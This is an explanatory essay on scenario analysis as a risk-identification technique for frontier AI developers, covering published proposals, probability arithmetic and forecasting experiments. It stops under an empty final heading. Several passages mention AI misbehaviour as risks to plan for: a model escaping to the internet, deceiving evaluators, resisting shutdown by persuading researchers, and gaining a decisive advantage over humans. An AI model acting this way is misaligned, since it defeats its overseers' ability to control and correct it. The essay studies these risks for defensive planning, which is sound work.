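# Scenario analysis as a way for frontier AI developers to identify risks

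## What scenario analysis is and how Koessler and Schuett apply it to AI developers

Scenario analysis is a planning technique in which people describe several ways the future could unfold, then consider what each would mean for them. Armed forces, oil companies, town planners and climate researchers use it when they have to prepare for an outcome they cannot forecast with confidence.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023), both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommended scenario analysis to companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies, now more often called frontier AI developers, aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Koessler and Schuett had catastrophic risks in mind, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption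 of the global political order. A developer would want scenario analysis to uncover failures that its staff would otherwise have missed, but it might produce persuasive stories instead.

### Its place in risk assessment

Koessler and Schuett follow international standards that divide risk assessment into three steps. Risk identification means finding and describing risks and their sources. Risk analysis means working out how a risk could come about, how likely it is and what harm it would do. Risk evaluation means deciding whether the risk is acceptable or needs countermeasures. For example, an employee identifies a risk by realising that a model could help someone make a pathogen. The company then analyses the risk by estimating how much the model would help and how many people it would help, and evaluates it by deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The countermeasures themselves belong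 to a later stage, risk treatment.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a leading catalogue of risk assessment techniques, the standard IEC 31010. Its current edition, *Risk management* (2019), lists scenario analysis among the techniques for identifying risk, along with checklists and failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how each part of a system could fail. Khazzam and Tophoff, writing for the International Federation of Accountants, quote the standard's definition of scenario analysis, in which an organisation builds "descriptive models" of how things could go. Because identification is the first step of risk assessment, scenario analysis succeeds if it turns up risks worth examining, even if nobody can yet put a probability on them.

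Scenario analysis began in military planning in the 1950s. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, trace it to Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who urged people to "think the unthinkable" about the consequences of nuclear war. Kosow and Gaßner (2008), in *Methods of future and scenario analysis*, write that General Electric and Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business at the end of the 1960s. At Shell in the 1970s, Pierre Wack created the matrix method that consultants now use by default. Bishop and colleagues counted more than two dozen techniques and regretted that most practitioners did not know the others existed. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, quote another writer's description of the field as "methodological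 chaos".

Koessler and Schuett arrived at scenario analysis by narrowing down a long list of techniques. They started with the IEC 31010 standard, then reviewed guidelines and textbooks and consulted risk managers in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which all have a long tradition of risk assessment. This gave them more than 100 techniques, though most of the popular ones were already in the standard. They removed techniques that consider only risks to the business, since an AI catastrophe would affect society as a whole, and techniques that neglect rare but extreme events. They also removed methods for keeping people reliable at routine tasks, because AI companies seemed to have no routine task where a mistake could lead to catastrophe. They dropped many methods for testing hardware reliability as well. Among the rest, they preferred techniques that can handle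 complex interactions between events, bring together people with different knowledge, and give some clarity about the future. They leaned towards qualitative methods because catastrophes that have never happened are so hard to quantify.

Koessler and Schuett selected ten techniques: three for identifying risks, five for analysing them and two for evaluating them. They included scenario analysis because it focuses on future developments and reasons forward from present conditions to their consequences. These reasons concern how well the technique fits the task, and none of the selection criteria covers whether a technique has a record of finding real risks. The standard does not cover this either, and BSI, the British standards body, notes that its edition makes no recommendation about how well any of the techniques works.

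### From driving forces to scenarios

Koessler and Schuett describe three broad stages of scenario analysis: developing the scenarios, searching each one for risks, and planning the responses. The first stage involves most of the important decisions, and Kosow and Gaßner, whose handbook Koessler and Schuett draw on, break it into smaller steps.

The group begins by choosing an issue and setting its limits. A developer might ask how competitive the AI market will be in two years, and must decide whether to look only at its surroundings or at its own organisation as well. Next, the group picks the driving forces, which are the key events or trends whose outcomes will shape the issue. Some teams find these through long desk research, others in a workshop. Participants often place each force on a grid according to how uncertain and how important it is. Important forces that are fairly predictable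 can take the same value in every scenario. The group varies the forces that are both important and uncertain, which Kosow and Gaßner call "pivotal uncertainties".

The group then combines the outcomes of these forces in every consistent way. It can draw an event tree, a diagram of yes-or-no events in order of time, or a scenario matrix, which crosses two outcomes of one force with two outcomes of another. Koessler and Schuett give an example about the competitive structure of an energy industry:

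| | Government steers the industry (dirigiste) | Government leaves it to the market (laissez-faire) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas development is favourable | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
| Natural gas development is unfavourable | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |

Each cell so far holds only a pair of outcomes, so the group writes a story for each cell describing how the world gets from today to those outcomes, in what order events happen, and who responds to whom. The story should be plausible, meaning that it fits what people already know, but it need not be likely. In the same workshop or a later one, participants then go through the stories and ask what risks each one creates or makes worse. Finally, they discuss strategies and emergency plans, which are part of risk treatment rather than risk assessment.

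Koessler and Schuett name driving forces for AI but do not draw a matrix. The matrix below is an illustration that uses two forces from their list, the open release of models and the regulatory approach. The outcomes and the risks in the cells are not theirs. "Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

| | Binding rules before release | Voluntary commitments only |
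|---|---|---|
| Leading developers publish their models' weights | A regulator orders the withdrawal of a dangerous model, but thousands of copies are already on private machines | Users strip out the safeguards, and no developer can see what they do with the copies |
| Leading developers keep their weights private | Every company prepares its models for the same official test, and all of them inherit its blind spots | Rivals cut safety testing short to release first, and no outsider can check |

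The story for the top left cell might begin with a new law that requires developers to pass a set of tests before release. Several pass and publish their models' weights. Eight months later, researchers find that a cheap modification enables one of the models to give competent help with making a pathogen. The regulator withdraws its approval and the developer takes down the download page, but people still have the copies they downloaded. The risk is that both the law and the company's emergency plan depended on someone being able to switch the model off. One response would be to test modified versions before publishing any weights.

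That risk becomes apparent only when the two forces are considered together, which is how a matrix can add to a plain list of worries. But this matrix would not help anyone identify the risk of a model that behaves well in testing and badly in use, because neither force has any bearing on it.

Adding forces is the obvious remedy, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. If each force has two possible outcomes, *n* forces produce 2ⁿ combinations, so two forces give four, three give eight and five give 32. Five forces with three outcomes each give 243. Consistency checks remove some combinations, since certain outcomes cannot occur together. However, Kosow and Gaßner report from practice that people can meaningfully tell apart four or five scenarios at most, and that a full set of combinations becomes impenetrable with more than two forces. A group that considers five two-outcome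 forces but develops only four scenarios therefore leaves out 28 of the 32 combinations.

Most of the selection happens before anyone writes a scenario. For the AI market alone, Koessler and Schuett mention six forces: the number of companies, their business models, the barriers that protect them from competitors, the open release of models, the predominance of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build), and regulation. Each matrix combines two forces, and six forces yield fifteen pairs, so a company that draws only one matrix leaves out fourteen others. The choice of forces therefore determines what the exercise can find, but this is easy to miss because a table with four filled cells looks complete. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, a typical pitfall of the technique is that readers take the four scenarios for the only ways the future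 could develop.

### Exploratory scenarios and risk scenarios

The word "scenario" can mean two different things. An exploratory scenario describes how a developer's wider environment could change. In a classification that Bishop and colleagues report, exploratory scenarios describe what can happen, as opposed to what will happen or how to reach a chosen goal. A risk scenario is narrower and traces a chain of events from one hazard, such as a dangerous capability of a model, to one concrete harm.

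Professional risk managers often use "scenario analysis" in the narrower sense. Airmic, a British association of risk and insurance managers, describes it as a "what if" technique for identifying, measuring and responding to possible risk events. According to ISACA's *IT Scenario Analysis in Enterprise Risk Management* (2011), written for people who manage information technology, a risk scenario is meant to make a risk concrete enough to analyse. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls for developers to produce scenarios of this kind.

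Koessler and Schuett mostly propose exploratory scenarios, which could cover the next few months or several years. Some are about AI progress, where a driving force might be a breakthrough such as the end of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Others are about the market, or about how events in China, relations between China and the United States, and the militarisation of AI might shape the geopolitical landscape. A developer can use such a scenario to foresee that competitors will press it to release early, but not to identify which safeguard would fail under that pressure.

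Their emergency exercise comes closer to doing so. Participants first list worst cases. Koessler and Schuett give three examples: someone leaks a model, evaluations reveal that a model has high situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested), or a model "escapes" to the internet. Participants then ask what could follow. People might use the leaked model for all sorts of undesired purposes, the situationally aware model would be more likely to deceive, and the escaped model could cause various types of harm. Finally, participants write response plans.

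These examples start from a specific failure and leave out the driving forces, but they are not full risk scenarios. "Various undesired purposes" is too vague to plan against, and the exercise assumes the leak without covering how it happened. A complete scenario might begin with a stolen password, continue with someone copying the weights and removing the safeguards, and end with an attack on a particular hospital network. With that much detail, a security team can say which step it would block.

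### Reasoning forward and backward

The fishbone method, another technique in the review, works back from an undesired event to its causes. The group writes the event at the "head" of a diagram shaped like a fish skeleton, draws categories of causes as bones, and keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers are no longer useful. In an aviation example that Koessler and Schuett cite, the event is a tyre failure. Under the category of machinery, the group identifies mismatched tyres as a cause and traces them to the replacement of an old tyre with a newer version.

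For an AI developer, the event might be a model avoiding shutdown during an evaluation. One bone of the fishbone diagram would be the model's capabilities, another the researchers, whom the model might persuade to leave it running, and a third the evaluation process. Koessler and Schuett ask whether there are moments when nobody checks what the model is doing, for instance between shifts. A scenario about the AI market in two years would be unlikely to reveal such a gap.

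The fishbone method has to start from a named harm, whereas scenario analysis can, at least in principle, start from conditions and identify a harm that nobody had listed. Scenario analysis is also better suited to feedback loops. A fishbone diagram shows only causes that lead in a line to the event, so Koessler and Schuett consider it unsuitable for competitive dynamics, where each company's haste increases the haste of the others.

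In the leaked model example, reasoning backward from the leak explains how the weights could get out, and reasoning forward explains what follows. Together they make one risk scenario. Bow tie analysis, also among the ten techniques, has the same structure, with causes to the left of the event, consequences to the right and safeguards in between.

### The recommendation and its limits

Koessler and Schuett give scenario analysis the middle of their three grades, "recommended", together with the fishbone method, causal mapping and bow tie analysis. They "strongly recommend" risk taxonomies, risk matrices (tables that rank risks by likelihood and consequence) and the Delphi technique, in which experts give forecasts anonymously and revise them after reading each other's reasons. They "encourage" three other techniques, the lowest grade.

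Koessler and Schuett suppose that AI companies already write scenarios for business decisions, and ask them to write scenarios for catastrophic risks too, covering several time horizons and including emergencies. Brainstorming and group discussion are enough to begin with. Companies can add expert forecasts, statistical methods or outside consultants if an issue proves very complex or important. They can also search scenarios published by others for risks.

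Koessler and Schuett list three modest benefits of scenario analysis. Driving forces tie a scenario to existing information, even when there is little of it, which "may" make the scenario more realistic than one produced by brainstorming alone, though they cite no comparison of the two. The technique also makes a group consider several futures systematically instead of fixing on one, which seems prudent when the stakes are so high. Finally, a finished scenario can serve as a warning system, because if events keep following its path, the company knows that things are moving in a dangerous direction.

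Koessler and Schuett think scenario analysis is best suited to providing background information. Concrete decisions, such as whether to release a particular model, require other tools as well. For novel and complex problems, they advise using several techniques together, and scenario analysis combines easily with the others. For example, a taxonomy of risks can suggest driving forces, the driving forces can become categories in a fishbone diagram, causal mapping can show how the risks affect one another, and a Delphi panel can estimate how likely they are. They also warn that all ten techniques together will not be enough without methods made for AI, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities.

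Koessler and Schuett give two limitations. The first, taken from the IEC standard, is that there is little evidence that scenarios developed this way actually occur, so nobody should rely on them as predictions. This is a slightly odd test of risk identification, because the four cells of a matrix exclude one another, so at least three must fail to happen however good the analysis was, and a scenario that never comes true can still expose a weak safeguard. A better test would be whether the exercise turned up risks that other methods had missed, but Koessler and Schuett cite no study of this. A European Environment Agency review of scenario planning also found little compelling evidence for its often-claimed benefits, though the limited research did suggest some improvement in decisions and learning.

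The second limitation is that the technique includes no guidance on how to choose and combine driving forces. The result depends largely on what the participants know, so Koessler and Schuett insist on people with relevant backgrounds and skills. The grid of uncertainty and importance is of limited help, because the participants supply the ratings. Kosow and Gaßner add that small groups of internal experts often do this work in private. An AI company might well do the same to protect confidential information.

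Koessler and Schuett concede two limitations of scenario analysis that could support a harsher criticism, which they don't make, that it is mere storytelling. If little evidence connects scenarios with later events, a group has no outside check on the stories it finds convincing. Participants can also choose forces that lead to a danger they already believed in if no rule governs the choice, and their matrix will look as systematic as any other.

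## Theoretical arguments about what an imagined scenario can show

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can estimate the risks of frontier AI without storytelling. People can give a probability only to an event that someone has described, and the record of past harms contains no unprecedented events, so estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe must begin with describing one.

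Nobody has described most AI catastrophes as well as doctors have described liver damage. When a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what the damage looks like and how serious it is, so they only have to find out how often the drug causes it. People also tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

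Estimating the probability of an event does not always require a description of it. Critics of a reactor safety study worried about accidents that the analysts had not thought of. In response, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposed adding a category called "other" to the list of accidents and estimating its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The evidence is that no such accident has happened yet, since otherwise it would be on the list.

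This evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching. If unlisted accidents happened once in ten years on average, three years without one would have a probability of about 0.74, while 100 years without one would be almost impossible. The nuclear industry can pool the experience of many similar plants. AI developers have only a few years of experience, mostly with models weaker than the ones they are about to release. A safety team also cannot act on an "other" category, because nobody can say what the accident would destroy or which safeguard would stop it. Garrick himself later called incompleteness the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis. People can therefore estimate roughly how often unlisted accidents happen overall, but they need a description of an accident before they can estimate its damage or prevent it.

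### What a scenario adds to an estimate of losses

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have happened. Writing a scenario moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. To work out what this is worth, they start from a standard insurance formula:

*X*(*t*) = Σ *Z*ᵢ, summed from *i* = 1 to *N*(*t*)

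Here *X*(*t*) is the total loss up to time *t*, *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes by then, and *Z*ᵢ is the loss from the *i*-th catastrophe. The catastrophes follow a Poisson process, so they arrive at random at a constant average rate, however long ago the last one was. If that rate is λ per year and the average loss per catastrophe is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that catastrophes of a familiar kind happen at a rate of 0.1 a year and cost $1 billion each, so the expected annual loss is $0.1 billion. A team then imagines a new kind of catastrophe that would cost $50 billion, and guesses its rate at 0.01 a year. That adds $0.5 billion, and the total rises to $0.6 billion. Five-sixths of the new total depends on the guess:

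| Guessed rate of the imagined catastrophe | Expected annual loss from it | Total expected annual loss | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 a year | $0.05 billion | $0.15 billion | 99% |
| 0.01 a year | $0.5 billion | $0.6 billion | 90% |
| 0.1 a year | $5 billion | $5.1 billion | 37% |

Ten years without an incident would be unsurprising at either of the two lower rates, so that record would not show which rate was right, even though one total is four times the other.

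Carpenter and colleagues compare an estimate that includes imagined events with that of a hypothetical analyst who writes no scenarios but still notices an imagined risk with probability π. On average, the analyst's estimate differs from theirs by (π − 1) × λ × ξ, where λ and ξ are the estimates for the imagined events. With π at 0.2 and the figures above, the analyst's estimate is on average $0.4 billion lower than theirs.

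They call this shortfall a bias, but they measure it against their own estimate rather than the true risk. Their claim amounts to saying that leaving a positive number out of a sum makes the sum smaller. If the true rate of the imagined catastrophe is 0.0001 a year, the true total is $0.105 billion. An analyst who ignored the scenario would then be nearly right with an estimate of $0.1 billion, while the estimate from the team that imagined it would be almost six times the true total.

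If a company leaves out an imagined risk, its error equals the risk's true expected loss. If it includes the risk, its error is the difference between its guess and the true figure, which is smaller only if the guess is less than twice the true figure. Any underestimate is therefore better than an omission, but a guess of more than double the true figure is worse. Carpenter and colleagues hold that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it generates new scenarios, but this is true only if the bias doesn't inflate the estimates too much. A company might still prefer to err on the high side because being unprepared can do far more harm than being overprepared, though this doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

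The model also needs several assumptions:

- **Errors in the estimated losses average out to zero.** Extra scenarios then make the estimate noisier without pushing it up or down. Yet Carpenter and colleagues concede that imagined losses get no reality check, and that writers may favour dramatic events or the risks they understand best. Such errors can all point the same way, and more scenarios from the same writers won't cancel them. This part of the model also puts the error only in the size of the loss, although the rate is usually harder to guess.
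- **The average loss is finite.** For some distributions with very extreme outcomes it isn't, and λ × ξ then has no value to estimate.
- **Catastrophes arrive independently.** In reality, a newly discovered weakness could set off a series of attacks. The expected loss stays the same if the average rate is right, but several disasters in one year become more likely. A misaligned AI system might also choose the harmful actions that people had not prepared for, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret.
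- **Nobody forgets.** The model treats every imagined event as permanently on record, in enough detail for others to estimate its cost. A company with high staff turnover may not manage this.

### Separating the writers from the underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed scenario and give it to a separate community of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers. The underwriters would estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. The agency would then combine their estimates with figures for observed events, publish the result and write another scenario.

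Separating the writers from the underwriters should let the underwriters treat a frightening story sceptically and give it a low frequency. This works in Carpenter and colleagues' model because they assume that the underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the imagined disaster grows. They also consider underwriters who are as anxious as the writers. In that case, an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to delay or ban a technology by mistake, which an analyst who had never heard the story might avoid. Even in separate organisations, the two groups may not judge independently, since both may have learned about AI from the same few papers.

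Their precedent is the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. The Treasury sends insurers an imagined attack and asks what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, and the wind carries radioactive caesium about ten kilometres to the northeast. Insurers estimate the property damage, business interruption and medical claims of workers in the area. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the Treasury has used a new scenario every year. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) still includes a section of projections based on the insurers' answers.

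This precedent covers only half of the proposal, because the Treasury asks mainly for losses. Insurers can calculate those from the buildings and payrolls they insure in the affected streets, without knowing how likely such an attack is. But the invented figures above depended most on a rate, which the Atlanta exercise does little to help estimate. Carpenter and colleagues did not test their full process, and they think the best way to find out whether it is useless is to try it.

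### Long chains and alternative routes

Carpenter and colleagues want their scenarios to be "thick" with causal detail. But adding a detail can lower a scenario's probability and never raise it, because every future that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one. If a scenario has five steps, each with a probability of 0.7 given that the earlier steps have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Experiments on the "conjunction fallacy" suggest that people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely than a less detailed one.

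Taken literally, the Atlanta bombing scenario has a probability close to zero because it specifies an exact street corner, hour and date. Kaplan and Garrick avoid this problem by treating each scenario as a category, so "pipe break" covers breaks of every kind and size. Underwriters could likewise estimate the rate of radiological attacks on large American cities. But the estimate would then depend on how broadly they defined the category, and the categories must not overlap, or the same attack will be counted twice.

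Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. If someone estimates each of the five steps separately at 0.7, the product is about 0.17, but this ignores common causes. A careless company might fail at all five steps for the same reason, and the true figure could then be as high as 0.7. The result also depends on the number of steps, which is partly a matter of style. Splitting each step in two while keeping the probabilities at 0.7 cuts the product to about 0.03. The smaller steps should have probabilities of about 0.84, but people may not adjust them enough. The product also covers only one route to the harm, and there may be others.

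Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) argues that any one of several failures could be enough for disaster, so a low probability for one scenario doesn't show that disaster is improbable. If there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 0.02, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. The paper describes four ways in which AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humans. In one of them, people gradually hand over more of the economy to AI because it is profitable, with no sudden leap in intelligence. A later book chapter by Sotala also considers how an AI might become autonomous, when it might turn against people, and how many AI systems there might be.

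This calculation fails when the routes are not independent. Suppose all ten require a model that can copy itself without anyone noticing, and the probability of such a model is 0.1. If each route has a probability of 0.2 once such a model exists, its overall probability is still 0.02. But the probability that at least one route occurs falls to about 0.09, because none of them can happen without such a model. The figure would be only 0.02 if the ten routes always occurred together, and 0.20 if no two could occur together. Sotala notes that his own four scenarios are not mutually exclusive, so adding up their probabilities would count some futures more than once. A worried writer can also make a disaster look likely by listing ten versions of the same theft as ten routes, just as a sceptic can make it look unlikely by splitting its steps.

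Real disasters usually combine conjunctive and disjunctive structures. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that occurs if two conditions both hold or if a third holds alone. Disputes over whether AI catastrophe is "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" are therefore often about which conditions are necessary and how they depend on one another.

### Finding a failure and ranking it

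Even an improbable scenario can expose a weakness. The earlier story about published weights revealed that the company's emergency plan relied on switching the model off. The company can confirm this by reading the plan, without knowing how likely researchers are to find a dangerous modification after exactly eight months. A failure mode only has to be possible, and engineers can sometimes check that by trying to cause the failure in a test.

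Detail is an advantage in a scenario because it shows where someone could intervene. Carpenter and colleagues describe a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. The authorities could respond to a suspicious query by monitoring laboratories and their materials. The same monitoring would also help against an attack on an airport, so it matters little that the exact scenario is unlikely.

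A company can imagine far more failures than its staff can fix, so it needs at least a rough idea of each failure's likelihood and damage to decide which to deal with first. The conjunction argument is a serious objection to ranking scenarios by how convincing they sound, but it doesn't apply to using them to find weaknesses.

### Joining scenarios to probabilities

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want developers to build risk scenarios and then estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, a combination they call risk modelling. Estimates made without scenarios miss parts of the risk, but decision-makers need estimates to weigh one risk against another. Touzet and colleagues object that most published estimates only measure what a model can do. A high score on a biology test indicates a hazard, but the risk also depends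 on who wants to use the model and what obstacles they face.

Touzet and colleagues draw on Kaplan and Garrick, who defined risk as a set of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*): what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula "probability times consequence". A $1 billion loss at a rate of 0.1 a year and a $50 billion loss at a rate of 0.002 a year both have an expected cost of $0.1 billion a year, but only the larger loss might bankrupt a company. They preferred a curve showing the probability of losses above each size, and then a family of such curves to show the analysts' uncertainty. In the invented example, a single figure of $0.6 billion would hide both the rare $50 billion loss and the uncertainty about its rate.

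Touzet and colleagues recommend training experts to estimate probabilities, using diverse panels, and revising the estimates as evidence arrives. They emphasize dependence between events. If criminals learn from 100 failed phishing attacks, the next attack is more likely to succeed than the first, and a model that treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the risk. They also use Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces each single guess with a range and draws from the ranges thousands of times to show how uncertainty builds up along a chain of events. If each of five steps could have a probability anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.59. If the experts' ranges are wrong, the simulation cannot correct them.

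*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining scenarios with forecasts that people can check. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) explains that scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to judge more than plausibility, whereas forecasters believe they can calculate odds. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, turns the proposal into a procedure. A team writes scenarios, breaks them down into driving forces and early signs, and turns the signs into questions with definite answers. For the scenario about published weights, one question might be whether a leading developer will publish the weights of its newest model by June. Forecasters give probabilities, which the team uses to reassess the scenarios, and a surprising answer is a reason to revise them.

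Forecasting partly provides the outside check that storytelling lacks, but only for the early signs. Forecasters can learn whether they were right about the weights, but whether published weights would lead to catastrophe remains a matter of judgement. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends using scenarios to find the right questions to forecast, points out that many questions about AI catastrophe have no similar past events to start from. In one tournament, experts and skilled forecasters debated the risk of extinction from AI for months, but their estimates did not converge.

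A number may also make a guess look like a measurement. Touzet and colleagues warn of "quantitative bias", the habit of giving numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise. However, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that reducing them to broad verbal categories such as "likely" made them less accurate. Those forecasts were about questions whose answers later became known, so the finding does not show that a guess of 0.01 for the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is informative.

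A company can limit the harm by working out how wrong the guess would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a safeguard would completely prevent the imagined $50 billion catastrophe. If it costs $20 million a year, it pays for itself at any rate above 0.0004, so the company could buy it under every guess in the table. If it costs $1 billion a year, the break-even rate is 0.02, and the company would have to distinguish a rate of 0.01 from one of 0.1, which nobody can yet do with confidence.

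## Experiments on how scenarios change judgement

### Stories and probability estimates

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul for the conjunction fallacy. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The second estimate should not be higher, because it requires an additional event. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters made the same mistake about a large drop in American oil consumption, which they rated at 0.22% alone and 0.36% together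 with a dramatic price rise.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the result doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Mentioning the invasion may have made an unlikely story too convincing. Or the forecasters who read only about the suspension may not have thought of a way it could happen, in which case the scenario usefully reminded the others of one. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can both stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to assess probabilities, which they think can be "highly misleading".

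Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggests that good scenarios may be especially prone to this. They gave 171 students a description of a businessman under police investigation and a list of possible findings to rank by likelihood. When one item was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the item added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. In similar problems, they found that a motive tends to have this effect if it is reasonable, fairly likely and not obvious. A safety team would want the same qualities in a risk scenario.

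The wording of a question also affects people's estimates. When students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure, even though it is part of the first. This fell to 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25% when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. A company could use the first change by having its experts estimate how likely the harm is, and then how likely each step is, before they estimate the likelihood of the whole scenario.

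Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, found a different distortion when he had political experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the Japanese economy. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post about the book in which he describes the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% beforehand, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes will happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had imagined Quebec seceding and Alberta exploring closer ties with the United States, and they came to find each possibility more believable without finding the others less so. They also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate.

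The specialists whom Tetlock calls "foxes", open-minded people who don't rely on a single theory, made this error most. "Hedgehogs", who do rely on one, made it less often because they tended to dismiss odd possibilities. This is a problem for an AI company, which would presumably pick open-minded specialists for a scenario workshop. The company would also find the error harder to notice. Canada's possible futures excluded one another, so a total of 158% was plainly wrong. But an AI model could be stolen and also help someone make a pathogen. The probabilities of such risks can properly add up to more than 100%, so the team couldn't tell from the total that it had inflated them.

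Scenario training may improve judgement. In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, Wicke, Dhami and colleagues summarise two studies in which it made geopolitical forecasts more accurate. The training took less than an hour a year, according to Collins in *Better forecasting*. But the trainers also taught people to keep the total probability of mutually exclusive outcomes within 100%, the rule Tetlock's experts broke. The improvement could have come from that rule, from thinking about driving forces, or from both.

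Wicke and colleagues' study shows that a scenario's internal quality is a poor guide to its accuracy. They taught 40 students at a Turkish university a brainstorming technique, then asked what might follow within six months if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. The students wrote 135 scenarios, of which 98.5% were fully coherent. Of the 176 forecasts in their first scenarios, 44% came true after Turkey made such a decision a few weeks later.

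That figure is hard to interpret because no comparison group made forecasts without scenarios. Most of the forecasts were also general, such as that other countries would help Syria, which people could have predicted without a scenario. The researchers counted a forecast as wrong if they found no reliable evidence for it, so they may have marked some correct ones as wrong. Still, a reader could not have told from the scenarios' coherence that more than half of the forecasts would fail.

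### Experts evaluating real investments

Companies usually write scenarios to inform decisions, so it matters whether scenarios change what experts recommend. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) identifies two earlier experiments on confidence, both with students, that had conflicting results. Business students in one experiment gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, while psychology students in the other became more confident than a control group.

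Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops at American transport agencies, with executives, government planners and other people who knew the region's freight needs. Before the first two workshops, each expert said whether the agency should make each of about 15 investments, such as a highway or a port, and how sure they were. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to a group that discussed one of several scenarios about the next 30 years and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. The groups later compared their conclusions. The experts answered the same questions again after working with one scenario and once more after seeing them all.

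Many experts changed their minds, but their overall confidence stayed about the same. At a port, 69.5% of 285 judgements changed after the experts had seen all the scenarios, while average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814. At a state transport department, 55.1% of 343 judgements changed, again with no significant shift in confidence. These results don't support the idea that considering several scenarios corrects overconfidence.

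After a single scenario, judgements tended to change in the direction the scenario suggested. Among the port judgements that changed, 62.9% of those about investments the group had found useful became more favourable, compared with 47.2% of all changed judgements. For investments the group had found wasteful, 68.6% became less favourable, compared with 52.8% overall. If AI safety staff react similarly, a team that works only on a scenario about stolen weights may come to favour spending on security, while a team with a different scenario may favour something else. The choice of driving forces would then matter even more.

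These figures need some caution. The experts' own votes helped determine which investments counted as useful in their scenario, so the link between the votes and the later recommendations is partly built in. No control group spent the day discussing freight without the 2040 scenarios, so discussion alone may explain some of the change. The statistical tests also treat each judgement as independent, although each expert made many.

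Experts were less likely to change judgements they had called certain. At the port, 36.5% of these judgements changed after one scenario, compared with 71.3% of all judgements. People can also disregard pessimistic scenarios about their own work. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) found in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times* that pessimistic scenarios did not change people's predictions of when they would finish a task. A developer's staff might likewise describe how safety testing could overrun and still keep the original release date.

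In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways to invest. Support for the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50% after they considered several scenarios. This is probably the most encouraging result for scenario planning, since flexibility is useful when the future is uncertain. However, participants could see from the questionnaire which options were more flexible, which may have hinted at the expected answer. Phadnis and colleagues measured recommendations, so their results don't show whether anyone discovered a risk they had missed.

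### Probable, plausible and surprising

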